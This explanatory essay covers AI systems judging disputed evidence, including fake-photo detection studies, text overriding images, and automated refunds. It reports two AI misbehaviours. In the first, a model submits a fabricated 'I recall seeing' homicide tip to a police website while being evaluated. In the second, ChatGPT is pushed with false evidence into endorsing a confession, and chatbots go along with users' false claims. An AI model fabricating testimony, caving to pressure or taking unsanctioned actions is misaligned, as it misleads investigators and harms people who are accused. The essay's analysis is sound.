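In 2025 an Airbnb host accused a London-based academic of causing thousands of pounds of damage to his apartment. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that he supported the claim with photographs, which she says someone had digitally manipulated. She pointed to mismatched pictures of the same wooden table. Black Enterprise quotes her saying that such differences are "simply not possible in genuine, unedited photographs of the same object".

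She also offered a witness who could confirm the condition of the apartment. According to Vice, Airbnb changed its position only after The Guardian asked about the case. The company offered her $670, then $1,140, and finally the full $5,700 she had paid for the stay. It also apologised, removed the host's negative review of her and began an internal review.

Airbnb said that a "specialist team" reviews all available evidence in damage claims, and nothing in these reports indicates that an AI system decided this one. The guest had every reason to trust her memory, but she had difficulty convincing someone who had not been there. An AI system deciding the claim would have had to judge whether the photographs were genuine and how much weight to give her denial.

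### Whether AI models can spot a fabricated photograph

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested AI models on the kind of photographs people submit in everyday disputes, such as those of damaged cars, broken furniture and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had six image generators each produce a matching fake of every one. They then asked four AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to classify all 1,400 images, and gave 136 people 20 images each.

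People detected 65.4% of the fakes but wrongly rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, including just over half of the genuine receipts. The models never misclassified a genuine photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 44.1% of the fakes. People detected 48.5% of the images from the most difficult generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, while the models detected 5.9%.

When a model classifies a photograph as real, that is therefore almost no evidence that the photograph is genuine. A model with these average rates would classify every genuine photograph as real, along with 94.1% of the fakes from that generator, so a "real" result would multiply the odds that a photograph is genuine by only 1 ÷ 0.941, or about 1.06. If Airbnb had run the host's photographs through such a model, a "real" result should hardly have counted against the guest.

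A verdict of "fake" would have been much stronger evidence in her favour, because each model classified all 200 genuine photographs correctly. However, a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 1.5%.

These models also gave little indication of when they might be wrong. They were less accurate when they reported higher confidence, and they chose the option "unsure" only nine times in 5,600 answers. Asking a second model would have helped little, because the four models tended to make the same mistakes.

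Models released since then may do better, but images from newer generators may also be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues tested images generated from written descriptions, whereas the Airbnb guest alleged that someone had altered photographs of a real apartment. An edited photograph might be harder to catch because most of it is genuine.

### When a picture and a description conflict

A false description can change a model's answer even if the model reads a picture correctly. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six small AI models an image or a recording with a description that contradicted it, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cup. They told the models to answer from the image or recording.

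Without a description, the models answered 88% to 99% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the material. When a false description followed the image or recording, accuracy fell to between 6% and 70%. Accuracy was 10 to 28 percentage points higher when the description came first, although the evidence was the same. In the tests with images, the order still mattered when the researchers told the models to prioritise the image.

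*MM-SystemOneBias*, a study from November 2026, found that the influence of false text depends on the task. Conflicting descriptions overturned an average of 43% of initially correct decisions about industrial faults, 17% of those about unsafe images, and 8% of those about document types. When the researchers asked about the false claims separately, the underlying models rejected 83% of them, but they often followed the same kind of claim when it was part of a task.

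Despite these results, an AI judge might not have believed the Airbnb guest's written denial, because the host had also described the damage in words and his photographs agreed with his description. The experiments also paired genuine pictures with false text. When the picture is false and the person's denial is true, a model that gives too much weight to text could reach the right answer for a bad reason.

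A document's format may matter too. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares models' responses to the same evidence as text and as an image. When the evidence contradicted what the models had learned in training, they were somewhat more likely to follow it as an image than as text, especially the commercial models. This doesn't conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, because the models here were choosing between new evidence and their existing knowledge, not between a picture and a description. The finding suggests that a screenshot of a false report might sometimes influence a model more than the same words typed into a form.

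### Automated refund decisions

Some companies already automate parts of such decisions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 17 merchants and 13 platform workers, one of whom had been both. On Chinese shopping platforms, software can approve a refund if the request meets criteria such as a price limit or certain keywords. The buyer often doesn't have to return the goods. Some buyers exploit this by using AI to add mould to a picture of fresh food or cracks to a picture of a screen.

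The honest party in these disputes is the merchant, who says the goods were fine. Merchants can ask the buyer for a video from several angles, but buyers often refuse, and by then perishable goods may have spoiled. Disputes that software can't settle go to human reviewers, but platforms and merchants tend to prefer a quick resolution to a strict check of the evidence, and platforms also tend to favour customers.

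The interviews can't show how common such fraud is, because the researchers chose people who had dealt with it. But they suggest that better detection software would solve only part of the problem. If checking a photograph costs more than the refund, a company can save money by accepting some fakes and leaving the merchant with the loss.

### ChatGPT's false confession

Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend trying to get ChatGPT to confess to a crime it could not have committed. He accused it of hacking into his email and texting his contacts (The Intercept, 2026). He used the Reid technique, a confrontational interrogation method common among American police. He first told ChatGPT that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, but it kept generating denials.

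Heaton then lied about the evidence, claiming that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a code flaw that made the hacking possible. According to Heaton, ChatGPT's replies still treated the accusation as impossible but acknowledged that it could not disprove his claims. He offered ChatGPT a written confession and reworded it until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final version attributed the finding to "OpenAI's investigation" and continued, "I accept this conclusion".

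In a person, this would be evidence of compliance but not of internalisation or a false memory. The statement accepts someone else's conclusion and describes no memory of the hacking. Heaton also negotiated the wording, so the text partly reflects what he was willing to write.

Another reason ChatGPT's confession is weak evidence of belief is that language models often go along with a user's false claim even when nobody has accused them of anything. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives the example of asking whether the film *Good Will Hunting* contains a scene referring to Adolf Hitler. It doesn't, and a chatbot will probably answer correctly at first. But if the user pushes, many models agree that it does and invent the scene. The same tendency could explain ChatGPT's confession even if ChatGPT had none of the self-doubt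 a suspect might feel.

To look for a more lasting change, someone could open a new conversation and ask ChatGPT whether it had ever hacked anyone's email. Nash and Wade did something similar when they recorded what students told a stranger in the waiting room after signing a confession. Unless the app had stored something from the first conversation, ChatGPT would probably deny the hacking again, because Heaton's claims would no longer be in the text it was responding to. Even if it repeated the confession, it might only be drawing on a stored note.

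The psychologist Saul Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT does not suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep, which make people more likely to confess falsely, and asked, "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" But an innocent person can usually check an accusation against some memory of what they were doing, which is an important protection. A chatbot may have no record of its activity outside the conversation.

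Heaton's attempt was also an informal demonstration with no comparison group. He tried lying after bargaining had failed, so persistence may have contributed to the result. He could have separated the effects of false evidence and persistence by running many conversations, using false evidence in half of them and equally persistent questioning without it in the rest.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

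A model can produce false testimony without any pressure to confess. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

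The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", followed by the name of a street mentioned on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

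Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

The words "I recall seeing" normally mean that a witness has a memory, accurate or not, but there was no witness or memory behind this tip. The model probably filled in the form with the kind of text people write in such forms. The tip named nobody, so it didn't accuse an innocent person, but a similar message with a neighbour's name could have.

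A chatbot's confession, or its claim to have witnessed something, should not count as testimony about what happened. To find out whether software sent a message, an investigator should check the account's access records and the company's logs rather than question the model again.

### Requirements for AI interviews and decisions

The evidence supports several requirements for systems that question people or judge disputes, but researchers have tested some of these requirements much more directly than others.

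| Requirement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Don't confirm or correct a witness's answers | Tested with chatbots: people accepted fewer false details without misleading comments |
| Take the person's own account before showing evidence | Tested without AI interviewers, with mixed results |
| Record what the person has already seen and heard | Supported by reasoning, not by the chatbot experiments |
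| Tell people when evidence may be fake | Tested on human viewers: specific warnings helped, but only partly |
| Ask the model about a picture separately, and change the order of the evidence | Tested as a way to expose inconsistent answers, not as a way to settle disputes |
| Allow appeal to a person | Supported by cases such as the Airbnb claim, which also show its limits |

An AI interviewer should begin by asking for a full account in the person's own words. This account is useful for checking later versions, even if giving it doesn't protect memory. Chan and colleagues did not ask participants for one before the chatbots began questioning them, so their experiment can't show whether it would have protected their memory.

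The system should then log every photograph, document and suggestion it presents, with the time. If a witness mentions a tattoo only after the chatbot has mentioned one, the log would keep a court from counting the same information twice. The log would be easy to produce because a chatbot interview is already text. It would not cover what the person had heard from police or seen online before the interview, so the interviewer should ask about that.

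Li and colleagues suggest checking systems that judge evidence by presenting the same material again in a different order. If the answer changes, the system could flag the disagreement or ask for more information before anyone acts on its decision. This check is sensible, but a model can give the same wrong answer twice, and Tan and colleagues' models often accepted fakes. The system should therefore state in its decision whether anyone has established where a photograph came from, and should not treat a failure to find signs of editing as proof that the photograph is genuine.

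A person reviewing an AI decision may catch errors that the AI misses, since Tan and colleagues found that people's and models' mistakes were largely unrelated. But having both look at the picture would help little with the most difficult fakes. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would catch a fake from the hardest generator would be about 51.5%, compared with 48.5% for the person alone. The person would still reject many genuine photographs.

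An appeal to a human reviewer is more useful if the reviewer can check the picture against other evidence. Airbnb already had people reviewing claims, but its guest still needed a newspaper to take an interest. A reviewer with enough time and authority could have asked the host for the original files, compared the photographs of the table and spoken to the witness the guest offered.
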